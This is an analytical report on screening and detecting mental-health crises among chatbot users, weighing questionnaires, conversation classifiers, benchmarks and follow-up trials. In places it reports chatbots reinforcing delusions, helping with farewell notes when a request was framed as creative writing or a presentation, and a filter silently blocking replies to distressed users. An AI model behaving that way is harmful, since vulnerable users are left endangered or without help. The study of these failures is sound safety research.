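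Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot more of this would have reached the people around her, and that she might still be alive. The log cannot establish that, because Rottenberg was, by her mother's account, deeply ashamed of her illness and might have told nobody. The case shows that a person can hide suicidal thoughts from a professional and confide them to a chatbot during the same months. It doesn't show how often this happens, since people who confided in a chatbot and then got help rarely make the news. It also doesn't show how she would have answered a questionnaire at sign-up, when she may not yet have been ill. If she had been ill and had expected a truthful answer to lock her out, she might have hidden her suicidal thoughts on the form out of the same shame that kept her from telling her therapist.

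### Concealment, lack of insight and careless clicking

Users can also give false answers without meaning to. People with psychosis or mania often lack insight, meaning they do not recognize that they are ill. A man who believes he has made a historic discovery would sincerely deny having false beliefs, and a woman in a manic episode may feel better than she has in years and score close to zero on the PHQ-9. Promising users that nothing bad will follow from their answers does not help if they think they have nothing to report. Asking about particular experiences, as the PQ-16 does, partly avoids this problem because a person can report hearing voices without regarding them as a symptom.

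Honest people can also understand a question differently from the person who wrote it. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 participants said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When shown a list of specific thoughts, 46 of them chose "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". *Inpatients with a history of suicide attempts in routine clinical care* cites evidence that inconsistent reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior are unlikely to result from deliberate concealment. Supporters of screening could fairly conclude that better questions would identify some of the people who are missed.

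Careless clicking produces both false negatives and false positives. Many people click through a form that stands between them and an app without reading it, as they do with the terms of service. Someone who picks the first option for every question on the PHQ-9 scores zero and passes. Someone who clicks at random has about an 88% chance of scoring 10 or more and being flagged. If 1% of 100 million users answered at random, about 880,000 would be flagged. The company could discard forms completed implausibly fast, but it would then have to ask those users again.

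### Retakes, new accounts and rival services

A user who fails the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, can pass a retake just by answering differently, whereas a candidate who fails a driving test has to drive better. A user who is refused access learns that they need to report fewer symptoms. If the company makes people wait before a retake, they can open a new account, and other users will soon describe online what the questions are for.

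Users can also evade existing safeguards. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that nothing stops a person from using a different account with no trusted contact. A company could tie each test to a verified identity, but users would then face a document check as well as a psychiatric one, and they could still switch to a competitor that didn't screen. Screening would keep out some people, who would give up after the first refusal. But after a few months, the remaining users would include people who had learned to pass, and the company would have low risk scores on file for them. It might then monitor them less closely than if it had never screened them.

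### If half of those at risk conceal it

In the earlier example of 100 million users, the PHQ-9 missed 1.2 million of the 8 million who were depressed, even with honest answers. If half of the 8 million understate their symptoms to stay below the threshold, the test misses all 4 million of them, plus 15% of the 4 million who answer honestly, or 600,000. The total is 4.6 million, nearly four times the original 1.2 million.

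In general, if a share *c* of the people with the condition conceal it, the effective sensitivity is the published sensitivity × (1 − *c*). The number of false alarms stays at 13.8 million as long as healthy people answer as before:

| Depressed users who conceal | Correctly flagged | Missed | Effective sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 million | 1.2 million | 85% | 33% |
| A quarter | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 64% | 27% |
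| Half | 3.4 million | 4.6 million | 43% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 1.7 million | 6.3 million | 21% | 11% |

A better questionnaire would barely help. Even one with perfect sensitivity would miss 4 million people if half of those with depression concealed it. Lowering the threshold would still miss people who answer "not at all" to every question, and it would flag more honest people with mild symptoms, so the platform would mainly restrict people who told the truth.

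The figure of one half is invented but not extreme. If the anonymous answers in Warner's study were accurate, routine screening found only about a third of the soldiers with depression or PTSD and about a quarter of those with suicidal thoughts. Chatbot users might conceal less because they have less at stake than soldiers do.

### Whether a test without a penalty escapes the problem

People seem less likely to answer honestly the more they stand to lose by it. US lawmakers have drawn this conclusion about aviation. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* reports that in September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to encourage both groups to seek mental health care, though it still needed House approval. Regulators can't easily abandon medical checks on pilots, whose illness may endanger passengers, but a chatbot company has more freedom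 to remove the penalty for an honest answer.

Dropping the punishment would probably lead many more users to answer honestly, but not all. The phone surveys carried no punishment, and most people with suicidal thoughts still understated or hid them, perhaps because they did not want a follow-up call. An offer of a counselor gives users who dread being contacted a reason to hide their thoughts. Letting them decline any follow-up should weaken that reason if they believe the company, but they may still fear that it will share their answers. Some users would also still answer inaccurately because they lack insight or click carelessly.

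Users would probably answer most honestly on the private self-test suggested earlier, but the company could not base any decision on a score it never sees. If the company used the scores to restrict access, users would have a reason to answer falsely.

A company could measure this effect among its own users by giving the PHQ-9 to three randomly assigned groups. It would tell one group that the answers are anonymous, another that a high score brings an offer of support, and the third that a high score may delay access. Because assignment is random, the groups should have similar rates of depression. If 20% of the anonymous group scored 10 or more but only 8% of the group facing a delay did, the threat of delay would have removed more than half of the high scores.

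## How well distress is detected during conversations

A detector that reads conversations avoids some of the problems with screening forms. The user has no obvious right answer to pick, and some people tell a chatbot things they would hide from a doctor. But the detector can use only what the user types, and it has to find rare cases among a very large number of ordinary conversations.

### From a message to a response

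Suppose a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. A classifier estimates how likely the message is to express suicidal thoughts. If the score is above a threshold, the system responds, for example by showing a crisis line, making the chatbot answer more cautiously, moving the conversation to a safer model or alerting a human reviewer, as ChatGPT's trusted contact feature does.

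Some systems check messages in two stages because running a large language model on every message is slow and expensive. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental health support. A fast model, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards those it classifies as false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

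Slingshot also trained the chatbot itself to recognize danger and give crisis resources in its replies, so a user can still get help if the classifier fails. The chatbot and the classifier can respond differently without either being wrong. For example, if someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, the classifier may show a banner while the chatbot continues the conversation normally.

A lower threshold for flagging conversations catches more people in danger but raises more false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million conversations contain signs of suicidal planning. A loose setting with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity would catch 1,425 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 others. A strict setting with 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag only about 1,000, but it would miss 450 real cases instead of 75. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI described the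 same tradeoff when it compared its detectors to tests for rare diseases. The loose setting might suit a system that shows a banner users can ignore, while the strict one might suit a system that contacts a user's family.

### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

Most tests of detectors use invented messages. Stamatis and colleagues instead examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December 2025, whose users had agreed to share their data for research. The researchers ran a separate language model, which they call the judge, four times on each conversation to check for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They used it only after the conversations had ended, to find cases that Ash's live classifier had missed. Psychologists then read the conversations that only the judge had flagged.

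The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chatbot had given crisis resources in its own replies. The other three involved self-harm. In one, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact another person but gave no hotline. In another, it calmed the user without mentioning any crisis service, and the user later said in feedback that the urge had gone away.

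The whole system therefore did much better than the classifier alone. The psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine cases, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the confirmed and presumed cases.

The researchers also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, which gives it a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a PPV of 54.5%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

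With only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be from 54% to 100%. The small number also makes it hard to judge how good the live classifier is. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, as in the sample, there would be about 200 such conversations, and the 80 the classifier missed would be 40% of them.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, which is low partly because they divided the three failures by all 800 conversations that the judge had flagged, including 264 in which psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, three (3.8%) ended without crisis resources. The researchers also calculate from the random sample that Ash fails in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations involved any risk, so that limit would still allow Ash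 to fail in half of the conversations that do.

A former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writing in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), called the data reassuring. The data are better evidence than most companies offer. But four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, outsiders cannot check the private transcripts, and people who share their conversations with researchers may differ from those who don't.

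The PPV would also be much lower on a general-purpose chatbot, where fewer conversations concern mental health. If the base rate were 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning) and the judge made errors at the same rates, its PPV would be about 15%. Among a million conversations, it would flag 1,500 real cases and about 8,400 false positives. Given the uncertainty in its specificity alone, the PPV could be from 7% to 33%. Specificity might also fall, because users of a general chatbot quote bleak song lyrics, write essays on *Hamlet* and plan crime novels, which the judge could mistake for signs of distress.

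This calculation mixes two units, because OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users and Ash's error rates are per conversation. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, including indirect ones. With that base rate and the same error rates, the positive predictive value would be about 6%.

The choice of unit also affects how many people receive a false alarm. A user who has 20 conversations a week gives the detector 20 chances to be wrong. If it had a specificity of 99.2% per conversation and made errors independently, it would wrongly flag about 15% of such users at least once a week, even if none were at risk. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as the crime novelist. Multiple conversations also give the detector more than one chance to detect the danger when a user is at risk.

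### Test sets full of crises

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter built by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. The filter is a language model with detailed instructions for recognizing eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and eating disorders. Language models also wrote the 1,800 test messages, and two clinicians labeled them. The filter flagged 891 of the 900 crisis messages and seven of the 900 others, so 99% of the messages it flagged were crises (its positive predictive value, or PPV).

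The test was easy because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the non-crisis messages were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which a filter is unlikely to mistake for a crisis. On 794 messages from a data set published by NVIDIA, again half of them crises, the filter's sensitivity stayed at 98% but its specificity fell to 86%.

A test set that is half crises also makes the PPV look far better than it would be in ordinary use. The table applies the measured error rates to three base rates:

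| Detector and test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV if half are crises | PPV at 2% | PPV at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter, its own simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99% | 72% | 16% |
| Verily filter, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Ash judge, 600 real conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 99% | 71% | 15% |

Nelson and colleagues calculated the 72% themselves. They concluded that people should check the alerts, because even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to be used alone.

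They also tested a general content filter that OpenAI offers to developers, which caught 42% of the crises in Verily's messages and 88% of those in NVIDIA's. The comparison is partly unfair because Verily's set included categories that the filter was not designed for. But the 46-point gap shows that a single sensitivity figure means little without a description of the messages used to test it.

### Recognizing distress and responding to it

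Tests of chatbots often present a distressed user and score the reply, without measuring detection separately. VERA-MH, an evaluation by a team mostly at the mental health company Spring Health, does this for suicidal thoughts, using simulated users. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) call it clinically validated in *VERA-MH*. That is a reason to trust its scores as a measure of safe replies, but not evidence that a high-scoring chatbot improves users' mental health or prevents suicides.

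In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (TIME, October 2026), Nix reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. The article was probably based on DistressBench, which the data company Scale AI published that month with the same main finding.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. Each conversation had its own checklist of about ten items, such as whether the reply recognized the crisis and pointed to a suitable service. Three language models graded the replies, and their combined verdicts agreed with the clinicians' at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

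The median model met 82.5% of the items on recognizing distress, 70.3% of those on directing the user to help and 46% of those on de-escalation. The weakest model met only about 20% of the recognition items.

In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognized a crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step toward help. The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best-scoring model to 69.6% for the weakest. The user may still have received some help in these conversations, since a reply that gave a national crisis line but left out a safety step the clinician wanted would count as a miss.

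Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which, applied to the 35.3%, is about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis. The advice was more often generic or incomplete than absent, so "frequently fail to refer" is too strong if it means that chatbots offer no route to help.

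DistressBench also adds to the gap by scoring only the last reply in longer conversations. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a way to get help earlier and did not repeat it.

Models did hardly any better with users who were already acting on suicidal thoughts than with users who were only contemplating suicide. One model's content filter blocked its reply entirely in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. If a company counted blocked replies as safe refusals, this filter would score well.

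OpenAI's best-known results date from October 2025 and describe an updated GPT-5, which is no longer ChatGPT's default model. On deliberately difficult conversations, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide, from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI explains in the accompanying technical document that its main measure checks whether a reply contains anything its policies forbid. The figures are therefore not detection rates, and a bland reply that overlooked the user's distress might pass. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so small differences between scores mean little.

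OpenAI has since added harder and broader tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists mental health tests in which simulated users try to provoke failures. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

When OpenAI tested a new voice model in July 2026, the model scored better than the older voice mode on self-harm (0.96 versus 0.89) but worse on emotional reliance (0.82 versus 0.88).

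The broadest independent test comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model versions from eight developers, based on more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older ones.

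Researchers usually test models without the extra safeguards of a consumer app, which could make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Transluce also tested the apps and found that, apart from crisis banners, they were generally no safer than the models alone. When Axios (*Study*, 2026) asked the companies about the results, Anthropic and Google described their safeguards but gave no figures for how many people in distress they detect.

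### Hints, codes and requests for help with a task

People do not always say that they are in danger. One user of the chatbot Ash explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars, and colors showed how urgent the risk was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages because they mentioned neither suicide nor self-harm. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources, according to Stamatis and colleagues.

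That is only one case, but it shows a weakness of judging messages one at a time. Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter only on single messages, and warn that safeguards tend to fail more often in longer exchanges. A filter that recognizes current slang for suicide would still miss a code that one person had recently invented.

Distress can also be hidden in an ordinary request. Transluce found that recent models still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the user is writing about themselves. In a few cases, they helped with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist told Axios that models are not good at detecting distress in such requests. Some replies urged the user to seek support but still supplied the harmful text, so they would pass a test that only checked whether the reply mentioned a crisis line.

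A short excuse can have a similar effect. Stamatis and colleagues gave Ash's chatbot, without its classifier or banner, ten prompts about suicide and self-harm. About 0.4% of its replies were potentially harmful, but the rate rose to 10% when the user then said the request was for a presentation. Some people do prepare presentations or write novels about suicide, so a company that treated every such request as a crisis would annoy many users who were in no danger.

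### Early delusions that read like enthusiasm

Delusions are harder to recognize than suicidal thoughts because they can be about anything, and in the early stages they may look like a hobby. The man who became convinced he had invented a groundbreaking formula probably began by writing much like any excited amateur. Many people ask a chatbot whether their idea is new, and some of those ideas are good, so the question alone isn't a sign of delusion.

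To recognize a delusion, a detector would have to judge whether the user's idea was sound and how firmly they held it. It might also have to notice that the user had stopped sleeping or had begun to dismiss everyone who disagreed. A single message rarely contains all of this. Verily's filter includes psychosis among its eight categories, but most of its test messages stated the problem openly, which people in the early stages of a delusion rarely do.

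The Ash audit covered only suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so it doesn't show how well psychosis or mania can be detected. Stamatis and colleagues say that delusions and mania would need their own instructions for the judge and a separate check by clinicians. Signs of psychosis or mania are also rarer than signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If they appeared in 0.07% of conversations, and a detector had the same error rates as the Ash judge, about 8% of its flags would be right. It would almost certainly do worse, since even clinicians may disagree about whether someone is manic or just enthusiastic.

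Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had become much better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognize warning signs of other conditions, including psychosis, mania and eating disorders. The tests concerned teenagers, and the models have changed since, so the results may not hold for adults or current models.

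A chatbot can avoid encouraging a delusion without anyone deciding that the user is ill. In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The drop is large, though these are not rates for ordinary use, because many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult. A chatbot that questions every grand claim a little would have questioned the man's formula even if no detector had flagged him.

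### Long and separate conversations

Some signs of danger can be recognized only in light of earlier conversations. Suppose a user says on Monday that they can't see a way forward, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks how to find a good home for their dog. The question about the dog looks harmless unless the system has access to Monday's conversation.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a specially trained model that writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones.

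OpenAI does not give the rates before and after. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with an unsafe reply. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. A score that high could not rise by half, so the May tests must have been harder or measured something else.

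The summaries can also be wrong. They received an average factuality score of 4.34 out of 5, and a mistake in one could affect later, unrelated conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how users rated ordinary chats with and without the summaries. But the feature covers only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions, which often develop over weeks and many separate chats.

There is little independent evidence on long conversations. In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several user messages and 74.2% on those with one. But nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, and they may have been harder. Rein and colleagues also released 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one of Google's models misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to agree too readily. In ten, the model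 reinforced signs of psychosis. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, the results show that such failures can happen in long conversations but don't measure how often they do.

It is also unclear when a system should step in. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each turn of a conversation to find out where the chatbot's replies began to go wrong. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, although they agreed fairly well about the final reply. This disagreement makes it hard for a company to train a detector to act at the right moment.

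### What a detector and a questionnaire can find

| | Questionnaire before use | Detection during conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the first message; later only if the company repeats it | From the first revealing message onward |
| Coverage | Everyone who has to complete it | Everyone who types something revealing, including existing users |
| What it can find | Past illness, family history and current symptoms that the user reports | A crisis or change that shows in the user's messages |
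| What it misses | Later episodes, and symptoms that the user hides or does not notice | People who never mention their distress, private codes and many early delusions |
| What researchers compare it with | Usually a diagnostic interview | Usually clinicians' reading of the same text |

The last row makes the published accuracy figures hard to compare. A depressed person who uses a chatbot only for recipes would count as a miss for the PHQ-9 if they scored below the threshold. The same person would count as a correct negative for the Ash judge, because the clinicians who checked it would also have found nothing in the transcript. The judge's 100% sensitivity therefore means that it detected everything the clinicians could see in six conversations. Its sensitivity for all suicidal people, including those who don't mention it, is unknown and surely lower.

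A questionnaire can identify users who don't reveal their distress in conversation, if they answer honestly. It can also include a question about past psychotic episodes, which a user might never mention while planning a holiday. But unlike a questionnaire given before access, a detector can follow someone whose illness begins in the third month of use and show how the chatbot responded.

Users also have little reason to hide their thoughts from a detector that only shows them a phone number. If the company started locking accounts or calling the police, they would have more reason to hide them, as they do with the questionnaire.

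Detecting distress accurately may not be enough. NPR reported that ChatGPT responded to Sophie Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts by urging her to seek help, so a more sensitive detector would have changed little for her unless it had also led to a different response.

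## What happens to the people who are flagged

Giving a user a crisis line number, as ChatGPT did for Rottenberg, is one of the cheapest ways to respond to a flag. A company could also have someone phone the user, or it could deny the user access. Hospitals and clinics have tested several kinds of follow-up in large trials. No published trial has tested refusing people access to a chatbot, so the case for refusal depends on indirect evidence about what those people would lose and where they would go.

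### Screening with a phone call afterward

*Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) compared screening alone with screening plus support. The study, known as ED-SAFE, followed 1,376 adults who had come to eight US emergency departments with recent suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. The hospitals first treated patients as usual, then began screening everyone for suicide risk, and finally added support. In the last phase, patients were meant to get a second assessment from a doctor, a safety plan to fill in, and up to seven phone calls of 10 to 20 minutes over the following year. Within a year, 23% of patients in the first phase attempted suicide, compared with 22% in the screening phase and 18% in the phase with support.

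Screening alone therefore made almost no difference to these patients. But screening is mainly meant to find people at risk whom staff would otherwise miss, and the first phase could not include many of them because the researchers recruited patients whose records mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The phases also ran one after another, so something else may have changed between them.

The phone calls probably accounted for much of the program's effect. About 61% of patients in the last phase took at least one call, but only 37% of those who took the first call said they had received a written safety plan in the hospital. Ten advisers made the calls, nine of them psychologists or psychology fellows. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the program as hard to sustain without research support because it needed so many resources.

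In a later study, ED-SAFE 2, ordinary hospital staff provided the support. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*, the eight hospitals were already screening everyone. Staff then learned to write safety plans with patients, listing warning signs and ways to cope, and kept reviewing their own work. By the final phase, patients who had screened positive were 30% less likely to have suicidal thoughts or behavior recorded in the next six months.

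Screening in family medicine is closer to what a platform would do, because most patients come for other reasons. NIMH's *Primary Care Can Play Key Role in Suicide Prevention* describes a trial in 22 clinics with 333,593 patients. Everyone answered two questions about depression, and those who screened positive answered a longer questionnaire. Patients who reported thoughts of self-harm then answered questions about suicide, and anyone who reported a plan or intent in the past month saw a staff member the same day to write a safety plan. Suicide attempts in the 90 days after a visit fell from 6.0 to 4.5 per 10,000 patients, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

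But safety plans rose only from 32.8 to 38.3 per 10,000 patients. If the extra plans explained the whole drop in attempts, more than one in four would have prevented an attempt, which seems too many. Better conversations with patients may have helped, or part of the drop may be due to chance.

Active follow-up doesn't always work. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* compared patients discharged from a site with a follow-up program to similar patients from other sites and found no detectable difference in suicide attempts after two weeks, one month or six months.

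### When the follow-up is a message

Sending messages to flagged users would cost a chatbot company much less than hiring psychologists. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) tested two programs that relied mainly on online messages. The study included 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine depression questionnaire. Researchers randomly offered some patients care management and others training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing. All patients kept their usual care.

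Over 18 months, 162 of the 6,187 patients who received usual care alone harmed themselves, as did 172 of the 6,230 offered care management and 206 of the 6,227 offered skills training. The risk among patients offered skills training was about 29% higher than with usual care, though the true increase could be close to zero. Only 31% of patients offered care management and 39% of those offered skills training actively engaged with it.

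Gregory Simon and colleagues, who ran the trial, attributed the results to the low intensity of the two programs. They wrote that the findings "do not argue against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk", as Psychiatric News (2022) reported. That is a fair defense of screening in a hospital that can offer more intensive help, but a platform with millions of flagged users would be tempted to offer the same kind of low-intensity program.

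The trial most like pre-use screening is DISCOVER, in which adults in Germany completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, on a website. Researchers randomly assigned 1,178 people who scored 10 or more and had no recent diagnosis or treatment to receive no feedback, standard feedback or personalized feedback. The feedback reported significant depressive symptoms, advised seeing a professional and linked to a way of making an appointment. *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?* reports that the feedback did not reduce depression or lead to sufficient care.

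Cost is unlikely to explain the failure, since German health insurance covers treatment for depression. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports that most people opened the feedback, but only a third of those who opened it clicked on anything in it. About 87% of the participants in the analysis had already thought that they were or might be depressed, so the result gave them little new information.

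### What a hotline number achieves

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the American 988 crisis line reduces callers' immediate risk, and that few people call after a website or search engine shows them the number. The paper draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even those whose chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One person in that group grew frustrated with the repeated advice and went to sleep.

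Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts as the reason they had turned to the chatbot. Others had fought with their family or felt overwhelmed, and may reasonably have thought a crisis line was not meant for them. With so small a sample, the true share who would call could also be as high as about 6%. If ChatGPT has 1.8 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning, even 5% would be 90,000 callers a week. Showing the crisis line's number is worthwhile because it costs almost nothing, but a company that does only this cannot claim to have put most of these users in touch with a person.

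Ajmani and colleagues suggest that the chatbot should prepare people to seek help, for example by helping them work out whom to contact and what to say. This requires the user to still have access to the chatbot, and nobody has yet shown that it works better than giving them a phone number.

### Whether services could take the referrals

People who follow the advice may find no clinician available to see them. About half of US adults who need mental health services receive no treatment, according to figures cited by Ajmani and colleagues, and 12.8 million adults seriously considered suicide in 2023. Holly DuBois notes in *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert views from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist. In *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), a survey researcher suggests that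 chatbots might help fill the gap left by the shortage of clinicians, if their advice is sound. A company that sent its users back to those clinicians would widen the gap.

In the earlier example, the PHQ-9 flagged 20.6 million of 100 million users, most of them wrongly. Suppose the company offered everyone flagged the phone calls from ED-SAFE, 61% accepted, and each person who accepted had six 15-minute calls. The calls would take 18.8 million hours, or a year's work for about 12,500 clinicians.

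The family medicine clinics avoided this by narrowing the group at each step, so that about 38 patients in 10,000 ended up with a safety plan. The same share of 100 million users is about 380,000 people. Spending two hours with each would occupy about 500 clinicians for a year, which a large company could pay for. But chatbot users might be less willing than clinic patients to report a suicide plan, especially if they expected to lose access. Users would also need treatment after the calls. ED-SAFE's advisers spent part of their time helping patients get into treatment and stay there, which depended on places being available. The company could hire callers much faster than anyone could train the therapists they would refer people to.

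### What people with mental illness gain from chatbots

Many people with mental illness seem to think they benefit from chatbots, so refusing them access could do harm. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. However, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for such support than think they help. That poll measured opinions rather than outcomes.

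Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* gives weight to this figure but concedes that the data are a few years old and self-reported. A survey of users also tends to leave out people who quit because the chatbot made them feel worse, and it cannot include anyone who died.

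Ajmani and colleagues collected more detailed accounts from 53 people who had used a chatbot. About 79% were satisfied with how it had responded. Afterward, 22% tried a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that kept them going until they could call their therapist in the morning. About a third said they had no professional or peer available at the time, and a similar share feared being judged. But all 53 had chosen to use a chatbot and had volunteered to write about it through a mental health charity, and some would surely have called their therapist anyway. An advocate for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder warned the researchers that a chatbot can reinforce the disorder by giving endless reassurance.

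There is much less evidence about psychosis. The Danish hospital records describe both help and harm, and the Warsaw team's patients with schizophrenia were stable and under hospital care. Mindstrong, a company DuBois mentions, enrolled more than 10,000 people in virtual care between 2020 and 2023, all with a serious mental illness or a recent hospital stay. That shows such people will use digital services, but Mindstrong's patients also had clinicians to talk to. Experts GAO consulted think it is too early to replace professional care with any chatbot. A person with schizophrenia still has little way to know whether an ordinary chatbot is likely to help or harm them.

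Much of the help people would lose has nothing to do with therapy. Even Rottenberg mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. A refusal at sign-up would take this help away because of a score on a depression form. Someone whose employer expected them to use the chatbot would have to explain to a manager why they couldn't. For some people, the practical help is also disability support. One participant in the study by Ajmani and colleagues used a chatbot for help getting out of bed and brushing their teeth.

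### Where refused users go

Some people turned away would give up on chatbots, a few might talk to a friend instead, and others would try a competitor. Miers and Yeh argue that similar displacement has already happened on social media, where companies responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussions of suicide, and people moved those discussions to places with less oversight and support. They give no data on how many people moved or what happened to them, and nobody has measured this for chatbots either.

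Displacement matters more when some services are much less safe than others. In the tests with simulated users described earlier, some chatbots behaved safely with nearly every vulnerable character, while others did badly. If only the careful companies screened, they would send their most vulnerable users to the careless ones. People with some technical skill could also run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company would detect a crisis or show them a helpline.

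If half of the refused users move to a service that is twice as risky for them, the expected harm is the same as if the first company had let them all in, and the other half lose the benefits of using a chatbot. Refusal reduces harm only if the share who move, multiplied by the new service's risk relative to the original, is less than one. If 80% moved, the new service would have to be less than 1.25 times as risky. A law requiring every company to screen would limit switching, but it would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

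### Being told that you are at risk

People also learn something about themselves from a refusal or a gentler message. DISCOVER provides the best evidence on how such news affects them, because its researchers compared people who received their result with equally depressed people who did not. The team interviewed 820 participants by phone and found that 37% did not have major depression. Sikorski and colleagues found that feedback did not make people more depressed or more worried about their symptoms, and did not lead to more mistaken diagnoses or unnecessary treatment. The results were no worse for people the questionnaire had flagged by mistake.

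Suicidal thoughts may be an exception. The table shows the share of participants whose answer to the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead had worsened since the screening.

| Feedback | Worse after one month | Worse after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Standard | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Personalized | 8.1% | 13.1% |

Only the difference between 12.3% and 6.4% (37 people versus 20) was statistically significant. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they could not explain why standard feedback would do more harm than personalized feedback. The order of the groups also changed between one month and six months. The difference may well be due to chance, but a company should find out before sending such messages to millions of people.

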